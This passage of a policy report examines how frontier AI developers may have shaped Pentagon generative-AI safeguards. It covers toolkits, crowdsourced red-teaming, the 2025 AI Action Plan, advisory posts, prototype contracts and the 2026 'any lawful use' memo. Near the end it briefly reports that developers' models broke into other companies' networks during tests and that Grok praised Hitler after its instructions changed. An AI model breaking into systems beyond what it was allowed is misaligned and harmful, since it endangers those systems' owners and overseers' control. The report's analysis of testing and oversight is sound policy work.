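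Task Force Lima recommended that CDAO put testers into pilot projects and watch for new testing techniques in industry and academia, with support from the operational test office. Later in May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the test office's staff by about half, which presumably left it less able to check a supplier's methods.

### Crowdsourced red-teaming

CDAO also ran crowdsourced exercises to find faults in language models. The first was the AI Bias Bounty of early 2024, which CDO Magazine describes as an effort to find bias in AI systems. It offered members of the public money for finding unknown risks in language models, starting with open-source chatbots.

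The second exercise concerned military medicine. CDAO ran it with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specializes in testing AI with large groups of people. More than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts from the military tested three popular language models on two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. They produced more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases.

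A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's health system, but gave few details. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the total alone, or tell which of the three models did best, because it leaves out how many attempts the participants made, how many findings were duplicates and how serious the findings were. The exercise was better suited to finding kinds of failure that the department had not thought of. CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark data for judging future vendors, which would give it some test questions that no supplier had written.

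The method has several origins. Red-teaming was a military practice long before AI companies adopted it. Paying outsiders to find faults comes from computer security, and the department had done it since 2016 through its Hack the Pentagon program. Twitter ran a bounty for algorithmic bias in 2021. Frontier developers were early users of the method on language models. In 2022 Anthropic published a collection of nearly 39,000 attacks written by paid crowd workers, and OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before its release. In August 2023 Humane Intelligence helped organize a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies let visitors attack their models.

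Humane Intelligence's role in the medical exercise is graded "documented" because both partners acknowledged it. Frontier developers' influence is graded "possible" because they helped make the method familiar, but CDAO could have developed an AI bounty from its own experience with software bounties.

### The safeguards one by one

By the end of 2024 the department was using several safeguards that CDAO's announcement of the toolkit does not mention. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024) describes three of them in chatbots that the Air Force and Army had given their staff. The table grades these along with the practices in the written guidance. The grades are for suppliers of any kind, and no practice has a stronger grade for a frontier developer.

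| Practice | Where the Pentagon used it | Likely source | Supplier influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening out projects that do not need generative AI | GenAI Toolkit | Officials' own doubts about unsuitable uses | None found |
| Repeated testing in a controlled environment | Marine Corps guidance | Ordinary engineering practice; NIST's framework | None found |
| Benchmarks for military tasks | Scale AI's contract | Machine learning research, adapted by Scale | Possible |
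| Crowdsourced red-teaming | Two CDAO exercises | Military red teams, software bounties, AI developers and nonprofits | Documented for Humane Intelligence, possible for companies |
| Records of training data | Marine Corps guidance | The "traceable" principle of 2020; model cards | Possible |
| System-level guardrails | Marine Corps guidance | Developers' filters and system prompts | Possible |
| Retrieval from approved documents | Military chatbots | Research at Facebook, 2020 | Possible |
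| Checking one model against another | Ask Sage, an Army chatbot | A feature of the supplier's product | Possible |
| Closed networks | Air Force and Army chatbots | The department's own security rules | None found |
| Checking and labeling outputs | Marine Corps guidance | Earlier military guidance on chatbots | None found |

Model cards are short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it performs and which groups of people it works less well for. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in a paper published in January 2019. The Marine Corps does not use the term "model card" and requires a narrower record, covering where the training data came from and what it contains. Google's work may have helped make such records normal, but the department's "traceable" principle already applied to the Marine Corps.

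The Marine Corps lets the project team choose how to implement guardrails. One common method is an output filter, a separate program that checks a model's answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule. Another is a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user types anything. OpenAI offered a filter in 2022 and a place for system prompts in its developer interface in 2023, and other developers have similar features. A team that buys a commercial model will probably use whatever comes with it. The supplier may therefore have had more influence here through its product than through any advice to the Pentagon. But the product would have influenced how a team complies with the guardrail rule, and the rule could easily have been written without it.

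A retrieval system first searches a collection of trusted documents for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to the model along with the question. The model can cite the page it relied on, so the user can look it up. Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, named the technique "retrieval-augmented generation" in 2020. Breaking Defense reported that by 2024 it had become best practice in both the Pentagon and the private sector. That suggests a common source more than a particular supplier's influence. Officials also had their own reason to like the technique, because staff need to search the department's enormous number of manuals and regulations.

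Ask Sage, the company behind the Army's chatbot, offered more than 150 models and could use several to check each other. This works well when the models are different enough that they rarely make the same mistake. If each of two models is wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1%. But models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a false claim that appears on many websites, both will be wrong on at least 5% of questions, and often in the same way. Cross-checking therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent, and the department would need to test the models on its own questions to find out how many fewer.

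### Whether the guidance still applies

The documents remained at least partly in use after the administration that wrote them left office. The best evidence is a later Department of Defense instruction on the use of AI in public affairs, which Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman under Hegseth, approved, according to ExecutiveGov. Under the instruction, staff must verify that official information is appropriate to release, in accordance with the July 2024 memo and other rules. CDAO's memo was only guidance, but the instruction makes it compulsory for public affairs work.

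The Marine Corps guidance stays in force until the Corps replaces or cancels it, and its data office is supposed to review it by October 1 each year. Some of the policies it cites are no longer in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and that April the White House revised its policies on how agencies buy and use AI.

The toolkit's status is less clear. In January 2025 its website still used the name *Responsible AI Toolkit* and opened with a quotation from Hicks, the former deputy secretary. By August the name appeared as "Reliable AI Toolkit" in the notes to Stiles and Netessine's Mack Institute study, which suggests that CDAO had dropped the word "responsible" well before the AI strategy of January 2026 redefined it. Meanwhile, the Defense Innovation Unit had taken down the guidelines on which CDAO based part of the toolkit.

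CDAO's announcement of the GenAI Toolkit, which promised regular updates, was still online in July 2026, but that does not show that anyone was updating the toolkit or that project teams were using it. Even the Marine Corps, which tells commands to ensure that teams use an appropriate risk framework, offers the 2023 toolkit as one option alongside NIST's framework and the Defense Innovation Unit's guidance.

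## Public submissions and advisory posts, 2024 to 2025

Few companies' answers to Task Force Lima's consultation are public. The White House held a more open consultation in February 2025, when its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published their submissions, so readers can compare their requests with what the government adopted that July.

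OpenAI's and Google's submissions both carry a notice that the government may reuse their contents "without attribution". White House staff could have copied text from either one without crediting it, so the lack of credit in the plan is weak evidence against influence.

### What the developers asked for

OpenAI mainly wanted the government to buy and approve AI faster. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, complained of slow accreditation, "restrictive testing authorities" and inflexible procurement. Security approval through FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial customers. OpenAI proposed a faster route for companies that met certain criteria, and a temporary waiver that would let agencies try new tools on real data about a year earlier, while approval was pending.

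One suggested criterion was having a model in the top 20 of a recognized evaluation, such as MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. OpenAI would have met it easily. But a high rank on MMLU is weak evidence that a model can do military work, which was the problem CDAO had hired Scale AI to address a year earlier.

Lehane also asked the government to pay for models trained on classified data for tasks that might have no commercial market, such as analyzing satellite images. The agencies would probably need to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on their own premises. OpenAI wanted faster facility clearances too, which companies need for classified work and which could take a year or longer to get.

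Anthropic (2025) put more emphasis on testing. It wanted NIST to consult the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies and develop tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. It said the government would also need classified computing facilities to run the tests. Anthropic recommended that the Pentagon use all its existing powers to buy AI faster, and that a joint working group with the Director of National Intelligence's office propose changes to the general federal purchasing rules. It said the changes should maintain "rigorous security and reliability standards".

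Google (2025), responding to the same request, recommended that national security agencies use several clouds and models, choosing whichever suited the task. This would make the agencies less dependent on one supplier and help Google compete with what it called "legacy vendors". Google also opposed procurement requirements that applied just because a product contained AI.

None of the three proposed a new limit on military use. OpenAI came closest by including the principle that governments should not use AI to "amass power and control their citizens" or to threaten other states, but Lehane did not suggest a rule to enforce it. Anthropic did not raise the limits that were later the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon.

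### The plan's Defense Department section

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. The plan's official web page lists a section on driving AI adoption within the Defense Department. That section contains five recommendations, which appear in the full text published by the policy archive AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The table pairs each recommendation with the closest request from the three developers.

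| Recommendation for the department | Nearest request | Developers' influence |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the AI skills its workforce needs and develop them | OpenAI and Google: AI training for workers in general | None found |
| Set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | OpenAI: testing on secure federal premises; Anthropic: classified computing for model tests | Possible |
| List the workflows that AI should automate first, and make successful changes permanent | Anthropic: find every federal task that involves processing text, images, audio or video, and add AI | Possible |
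| Agree with cloud companies on priority access to computing power in a national emergency | OpenAI: government funding for computing power for national security models | None found |
| Turn the Senior Military Colleges into hubs of AI research and training | OpenAI: computing power for public universities | None found |

The proposals from Anthropic and the White House match most closely on workflows. Both used that word and proposed starting with a survey of existing work. But Anthropic wanted to give federal employees an assistant, whereas the White House wanted the department to automate whole processes. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima had also done its own survey in 2023, collecting about 180 possible uses. Officials could easily have arrived at the recommendation without Anthropic.

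The recommendation on emergency computing would require suppliers to give the government priority access to computing power they already have. Cloud companies might welcome such an agreement if it paid well, but none of the three developers had asked for it. OpenAI had instead asked the government to help pay for computing power.

The section does not include faster purchasing, which the developers seem to have wanted most. The plan never mentions FedRAMP, facility clearances or Anthropic's working group. The White House did recommend a procurement "toolbox" that would let any federal agency choose among multiple models. This resembles Google's request, although the General Services Administration would create the toolbox for the whole government.

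Even if the plan had included faster purchasing, it would have been hard to credit the developers. In his submission, Lehane welcomed the Pentagon's "recent efforts" to modernize how it bought software, so officials had begun this work before OpenAI wrote. The department then awarded OpenAI a prototype agreement in June 2025, a month before the plan came out.

### Safeguards elsewhere in the plan

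Outside the plan's defense section, the White House told the Pentagon to "continue to refine" its responsible AI and generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits. This is the plan's only direct reference to the kind of guidance CDAO issued in 2024, and it shows that the new administration did not intend to abandon the toolkits as of July 2025. None of the three developers had mentioned them, so the grade for the developers' influence is "none found".

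The closest match in wording concerns testing. Anthropic had recommended national security evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and the White House used the same six words when it told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Since Anthropic also had a known channel to the drafters, this would normally be enough to rate its influence "probable".

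However, CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, already had agreements with AI companies before Anthropic's submission, which asked the government to build on them. OpenAI and Google had also asked for government testing of national security risks. The six words are an ordinary way to describe such an arrangement, so "possible" is a safer grade. In any case, the government would use the evaluations to learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, not to decide whether the Pentagon could use it.

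On the day of the plan's release, Anthropic published *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, writing that many of the recommendations "reflect" its submission. The White House did not credit the submission. Anthropic also overstated one similarity between the two documents. It wrote that the plan gave the Office of Management and Budget the job of addressing "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles", a phrase that appears in Anthropic's submission but not in the plan. The plan does give the budget office several related tasks.

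Anthropic also praised the plan's support for interpretability research, which its submission had not requested, though the company does such research itself. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output. The White House had justified it on military grounds, saying that unpredictable models are hard to use where lives are at stake.

The many other respondents included think tanks, civil liberties advocates, business and media groups and the research organization MITRE, according to Just Security. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) found that some of OpenAI's proposals were similar to those of other technology companies. Mozilla, for example, also wanted the government to adopt more AI, so that part of the plan cannot be attributed to OpenAI alone.

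### The October 2024 memorandum

President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI was closer to a set of use limits. An accompanying framework sorted uses by risk. It barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove human control from steps critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Agencies could go ahead with other "high-impact" uses if they tested the systems, assessed the risks and kept people in charge.

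Two developers defended these documents after Biden left office. Anthropic encouraged the Trump White House to use both when buying AI for national security, because they allowed for pilots of frontier models and for thorough testing. Google recommended preserving existing "AI use restrictions", minimum practices for high-impact uses, and monitoring of AI in national security. Google did not name the framework but presumably had it in mind, since its list closely follows the framework's contents.

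These comments came about five months after the memorandum, so they cannot have influenced its text. They show that Google was willing to support limits on government use while a new administration was reviewing its predecessor's AI policies. Anthropic focused more on adoption and did not mention the prohibitions. The Action Plan does not refer to the memorandum or the framework and contains no list of prohibited military uses.

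### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

An Army program drew a lot of suspicion in the summer of 2025 because advice from people with Pentagon passes, unlike written submissions, is usually not open to inspection.

On June 13, 2025, four technology executives became lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201, or the Executive Innovation Corps. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), two of them were chief technology officers, Shyam Sankar at Palantir and Andrew Bosworth at Meta. The others were OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and Bob McGrew, who advised the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. McGrew had been OpenAI's chief research officer until late 2024. Weil was the only one of the four then working for a frontier developer, as this report uses the term.

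The Army described the four members of its Executive Innovation Corps as part-time senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects", but it had not chosen any when they joined. Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025) reported that they would serve one weekend a month and two weeks a year. The defense secretary's office had suggested the idea about 18 months earlier, under Biden. Sankar helped recruit the other three, according to a Wired account that Defense One quoted.

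The post gave the executives access to senior Army leaders but little authority, because a lieutenant colonel is fairly junior inside the Pentagon. The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* puts the minimum commitment at 112 hours a year, or about 14 working days.

### The conflict-of-interest objection

Critics worried that the executives could profit from the advice they gave. On July 1, 2025, the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. It argued that the executives had a financial interest in the department's use of AI and might use their positions, or nonpublic information, to help their companies. The group compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox", MeriTalk reported. Federal law bars employees from taking part in government matters that could affect their own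 finances.

Military.com interviewed nearly two dozen Army and Pentagon officials, along with analysts and congressional aides, for *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). They strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army had introduced the program. Several worried that any later contract with an executive's company would look like favoritism, even if the executive had no part in it.

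Army spokesman Steve Warren replied that the four were "not making acquisition decisions," that they would follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as other reservists, and that the Army wanted competition. This answers only part of the objection, because an adviser who never sees a contract can still persuade a general that the Army needs a certain kind of product.

The Army later described stricter rules. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), another spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, said members must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task.

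This could be consistent with Military.com's report that the executives would not recuse themselves from business with the department, although the two seem to conflict. An executive might be free to sell to the Pentagon as a civilian but still have to stay out of related matters while in uniform. Outsiders cannot check how well this separation works because the disclosures are confidential.

### What the unit is known to have influenced

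In June 2026 the Army credited the first four members of its Executive Innovation Corps with influencing data analysis for munitions supply chains, investments in the Army's own arsenals and factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology (U.S. Army, *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps*, 2026).

The Army officially confirmed that the unit's advice had an effect, and most advisory posts have no such confirmation. But the Army did not say who gave which advice or what changed as a result. Generative AI policy is not on the list, so the unit's influence on it is graded "none found".

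The recusal rule may be part of the reason. According to a comment in DefenseScoop's article, one member "cannot deal with any program AI" as a reservist, but had been very helpful on managing talent. If the Army applies the rule that strictly, the members who know most about generative AI are the least able to advise on it. The Army would get less of the expertise it recruited them for, and their employers would have less influence over its AI rules.

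The second group, which joined on June 10, 2026, came from the internet company Cloudflare, the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and Reddit, though the one from Reddit had already left it. Weil had left OpenAI by then, so no member worked for a frontier developer.

### Former officials and lobbying

AI developers also recruited former government officials to their boards and advisory councils. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board. Nakasone, a retired general, had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until that February. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council that included former senators and former defense and intelligence officials.

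Former officials know how the department makes decisions and whom to call, which helps companies that want to sell to it. But they no longer write its rules, and much of their advice concerns what the company itself should do. Federal law also barred Nakasone, as a retired general of his rank, from lobbying the department for two years. Anthropic's council was formed too late to influence the 2024 toolkit or the Action Plan. No public document connects either appointment to a Pentagon safeguard or use limit, so both are graded "none found".

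OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. The filings list the subjects discussed and the parts of government contacted, but they do not break down spending by subject, so they cannot show how much either company spent on Pentagon policy. They also cannot show whether any official changed a rule because of the lobbying.

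## The July 2025 prototype agreements and their advice clauses

In the summer of 2025, CDAO signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that made the companies advisers as well as suppliers. Unlike lobbying filings, the agreements specify what information the companies were supposed to give the Pentagon and, in some passages, why the Pentagon wanted it.

### The awards

CDAO invited offers through Tradewinds, an online marketplace where military offices look for commercial technology. CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance" on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. OpenAI suggested a similar measure to the White House in 2025, but public benchmarks were already the usual way to compare models, so the resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the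 definition.

OpenAI won the first agreement in June 2025, but people usually date the whole group to July because CDAO (2025) announced the awards to all four companies on July 14. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million.

The department is known to have committed much less than the ceiling. A contract notice on the Department of War website shows that it committed $1,999,998 to Anthropic when the agreement was signed, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's procurement record *HQ08832590012* lists the same amount for OpenAI. By the end of March 2026, the department had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar.

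Most of the possible revenue therefore depended on later decisions by the Pentagon. An OpenAI spokesperson said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. A company in that position has a reason to give advice that leads the Pentagon to buy more.

The public statements of 2025 contained little about advice. CDAO wrote that it wanted the companies' "technology and talent" and that the awards would help them understand national security needs. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) described Google's chips, software for AI agents and cloud infrastructure. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that xAI used the occasion to launch a product line called Grok for Government.

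The other two companies disclosed a little more. Anthropic said it would exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback" with the department and help it anticipate how adversaries might use AI. OpenAI (2025) offered government customers "insight into what's coming next" to help them plan ahead. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, told DefenseScoop that CDAO was creating a framework for using the company's expertise.

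### How the contracts became public

The wording of the agreements became public almost 14 months later, after the news site The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Sam Biddle's September 8, 2026 article in The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents and links to them on the group's website.

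The release covers the original agreements with all four companies and some later amendments. It includes one document on the use of OpenAI's models on classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

The government heavily redacted many of the pages. As the project grew, new versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government blacked out the descriptions of these items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section. If the agreements include specific safeguards, the redacted passages are likely places to find them.

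It is also unclear which documents are final. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. But when the site asked about a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's models, the Pentagon and OpenAI said the government had released drafts by mistake. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that one of these documents was the signed version, then retracted this.

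The advice clauses are more reliable evidence than that clause. Most of them appear in all four agreements, so a stray draft for one company would not explain them, and The Intercept reports no dispute over their wording.

### What the two sides agreed to share

The table lists the clauses as The Intercept quotes and describes them. No public document links any of them to a change in Pentagon policy.

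| Clause | Who provides it | What they provide | Public record of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing, toward the Pentagon | All four companies | Access to their best language models, and input to strategy on frontier AI | Prototypes became the basis of tools on classified networks; no strategy input is public |
| Information sharing, toward the companies | The Pentagon | Possibly test data, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI | None |
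| Feedback | All four companies | Comments on Pentagon strategies for adopting frontier AI | None |
| Briefings | All four companies | Model performance, case studies and expected trends; from Google, also adversaries' AI tactics | None |
| Seminars | Google | Several sessions on deploying "responsible AI" | None |
| Tabletop exercises | All four companies, together with the Pentagon | Engineers and policy experts to work through simulated situations | None |
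| Risk forecasting and threat ideation | All four companies | Predictions of the dangers that coming models may pose | None |

The information-sharing clause comes closest to giving the companies a part in policy. In its version, Google agrees to "inform DOD and CDAO" strategy on AI. The advice would go to an office that also drafts rules, but the word "inform" does not require officials to follow the advice.

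In return, the Pentagon could show the companies its plans for adopting AI. This would help them build what the military needs, but it would also give them an advantage over smaller suppliers, who would not know what the department intended to buy. None of the clauses that The Intercept quotes requires company staff who see Pentagon plans to disclose their finances or recuse themselves, as the executives in the Army's Detachment 201 must.

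The clause also lets the Pentagon share "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A developer could use these to find and fix its model's weaknesses on military work. But if the model is trained on the test questions, its score may rise without the model getting any better at the work. For example, a model that would normally get 70% of the questions right would score 76% if training on a fifth of them led it to get all of that fifth right and it still got 70% of the rest. The department could prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but the public parts of the clause do not show whether it does.

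Under the feedback clause, the companies are to comment on adoption strategies "to ensure that AI capabilities can be delivered and scaled" for the military. This purpose is narrower than the clause's name suggests and mainly concerns the speed and size of adoption. A developer could still use its feedback to recommend stricter tests, but the clause does not call for that.

The briefings would take place in both classified and unclassified settings, some of them at technical exchange meetings. Their subjects include how well the newest models perform and what they may be used for next. They could correct officials' mistaken ideas about the technology. They could also work as sales presentations, since a company choosing its own case studies will probably choose successes.

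The clause on Google's responsible AI seminars is the one most obviously related to safeguards. The seminars could influence how staff apply existing rules without changing any document, for example by teaching a project team which failures to test for before deployment. It is not known who was supposed to attend, or whether Google would teach the department's 2020 principles or the company's own. No syllabus is public, nor is any record that Google held the seminars.

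The Pentagon was also meant to influence the companies. Under the contracts, the exchange should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The department would describe its problems, the developers would adjust their models, and military users would try the results.

### Exercises and risk forecasts

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented situation and decide what they would do at each step. For instance, the organizers might say that an AI agent managing spare parts has begun sending them to the wrong base. The players must then work out who would notice, who can switch the agent off, and how the right base gets its parts in the meantime. If nobody in the room has the authority to switch it off, the exercise has exposed a gap that someone can propose a rule to close.

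A developer's engineer would be useful in the exercise because officials may not know how such an agent behaves when it receives conflicting instructions. The engineer might also steer the players toward solutions the company sells. An outsider would need the exercise report to judge which happened, and no report is public.

For risk forecasting, the companies were to predict what might go wrong with their next models. "Threat ideation" presumably means thinking up ways that people could misuse or attack them. The contracts describe frontier developers as having "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and "a clear vision of the next wave" of AI technology. According to the contracts, the Pentagon could learn from them about the risks of coming models and features, "to avoid strategic surprise" and reduce those risks.

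The argument relies on timing, because a developer can test a new model before the public sees it. If the developer finds that the model can detect serious software flaws without help, it can warn the Pentagon, which can then repair its networks before anyone else has the model. An outside evaluator without early access would learn of the ability only after release, and might need weeks more to measure it.

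Anthropic's July 2025 announcement refers to "our advanced risk forecasting capabilities", which differs by one word from the phrase in the contracts. Anthropic may have suggested the phrase to CDAO or borrowed it from the agreement it had just signed. CDAO may equally have written the clause for all four companies, since it appears in all four contracts. The grade for Anthropic's influence on the wording is "possible".

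Anthropic's announcement concerns adversaries' use of AI, but the contract clause is broader and covers the risks of the developers' own future models, including those the Pentagon might buy.

### Strong evidence of a channel, weak evidence of a safeguard

Of the cases so far, the July 2025 agreements provide the strongest written evidence that frontier developers had a way to advise the Pentagon. The agreements name the developers, the office they were to advise and the subjects of that advice. By contrast, CDAO did not name the companies that answered Task Force Lima's requests, and anyone could write to the White House about the AI Action Plan.

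Developers may also have continued to advise the department beyond the prototype agreements. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that the department planned to set up a working group with leaders from frontier developers, cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected to take part.

A contract records only what the parties planned to do. Tracing a safeguard to a developer would require the advice itself and a later Pentagon rule that matches it. None of the advice is public, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

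This report therefore grades all four developers' influence on the department's strategy for frontier AI as "possible". That grade is slightly generous, because the contracts show only that consultation was planned. The grade for influence on any particular safeguard, testing practice or department-wide use limit is "none found".

Influence on the pace of adoption is also "possible". CDAO announced the awards as a way to speed up adoption, and the prototypes led to tools on classified networks. But CDAO already wanted faster adoption when it signed the agreements, and the companies could have contributed just by supplying good models, regardless of what they said in briefings.

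OpenAI said in June 2025 that every use under its agreement had to comply with its usage policies, and its spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". If the agreement contained such a term, it would be a use limit that came from a developer, although it would cover only the department's use of OpenAI's models. The grade is "possible" because The Intercept does not quote such a clause from the original contracts and the Pentagon did not confirm OpenAI's description.

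Putting advice into contracts also makes it harder for outsiders to follow. The companies' submissions on the AI Action Plan were public within months, and critics could answer them, but the advice clauses became public only through a lawsuit, and the advice itself is still secret. In George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman describes a shift toward "regulation by contract", in which the Pentagon and technology companies set the rules for military AI through their agreements instead of through laws or regulations. According to the tip sheet, this may be a poor way to govern surveillance and autonomous weapons.

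### Should developers assess their own risks?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the risk-forecasting clause is a mistake. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. In her view, letting them decide what counts as a risk in matters of life and death is a "subversion of democratic processes". She would rely on independent assessment instead.

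Khlaaf also said the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and favor risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. The charge is persuasive for the arms race, because a Pentagon that fears losing one will buy more AI, but less so for existential risk, which also worries many researchers who have nothing to sell. Still, a forecast focused on distant disasters could leave less room for ordinary failures, such as a model inventing a detail in an intelligence summary.

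She also questioned the companies' competence, pointing to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The incidents suggest that the developers cannot fully predict or control their own systems, which undermines the contracts' claim that the developers have a "clear vision" of what is coming. But the public learned of the incidents from the developers, and a Pentagon office that refused to take risk information from suppliers would lose access to reports like these.

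The contracts' rationale and Khlaaf's objection are largely compatible. A developer can know more than anyone else about an unreleased model and still have a reason to play down its faults, so its warnings are valuable but it is a poor judge of whether a risk is acceptable. Under the clauses quoted by The Intercept, the companies provide forecasts and ideas but do not decide which risks to accept. In 2025 a defense official told DefenseScoop that the department itself would assess the models' risks during the prototype work (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

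It is unclear whether the department can evaluate the models well enough to disagree with a supplier. CDAO would not tell DefenseScoop whether or how it had vetted the four models before making the awards. Khlaaf noted that tests and risk assessments usually take much longer than CDAO took to award these contracts, and that the Pentagon had just halved its operational test office. She judged from public results that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. If officials have no test results of their own, a company's forecast could determine their decision in practice, even though the contract gives the company no such power.

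Khlaaf said independent tests should catch problems like the recent incident in which xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler after the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions. She argued that a supplier, or an enemy with access, can push a model toward a particular view. A supplier is unlikely to predict that its own staff will skew a model this way by mistake.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, proposed combining the two kinds of evidence. The companies would share their internal tests and benchmarks, and the government would also run its own. He said it would be "a big deal" if the companies gave the government their model weights. Testers with ordinary access can only ask a model questions and study its answers, but with the weights they can also examine its inner workings and retrain it to see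 what it might do without its safeguards.

Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its models' weights. It said it tests its models rigorously, was among the first AI developers to earn an international certificate for managing AI responsibly, and did well in public rankings of models' resistance to attacks and avoidance of hallucination, though none of these is a test of military work.

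Having four advisers helps a little, because officials can compare their forecasts and each company has a reason to mention dangers that its rivals leave out. But all four benefit if the Pentagon buys more frontier AI, so the comparison is least useful for deciding whether to use such a model at all.

Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the contracts seemed to be the first documents to spell out the extent of the companies' collaboration with the Defense Department. She described engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, and said the companies were "far more closely integrated" into military AI than people had understood.

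The clauses support her claim of a close relationship between the companies and the Pentagon. They provide for a regular exchange of plans, data and staff time, which goes well beyond selling software. They are less clear about whether the companies would have a role in killing. The quoted passages mention "warfighting" and intelligence analysis, but the descriptions of what the companies would deliver are partly redacted, and the unredacted quotations include no requirement to build a targeting system.

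Goodfriend also doubted the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic say they place on military use, since both had signed contracts that mention "autonomous systems" long before they announced firm red lines on autonomous weapons. The phrase is too broad to show that the companies broke their commitments, because it could cover an unarmed drone or an AI agent that files supply orders. The Pentagon's directive also treats autonomous weapons as a separate category. Close cooperation did not stop Anthropic from insisting on limits, and it later refused to extend its agreement to classified networks without them.

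## The January 2026 AI strategy and the "any lawful use" rule

Six months after CDAO signed agreements with the four frontier developers, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to stop accepting the limits such companies place on military use of their models. He gave the order in a six-page memorandum dated January 9, 2026, titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He sent it to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, so it binds the whole department.

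Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth started seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel, and AI agents for battle management. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment is the extent to which a model does what people intend.

### The orders and their deadlines

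Hegseth gave the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any department contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models without usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications.

It is unclear whether he meant existing contracts as well as new ones. The department would normally need the supplier's consent to add such a term to a signed contract, so the supplier could bargain or refuse.

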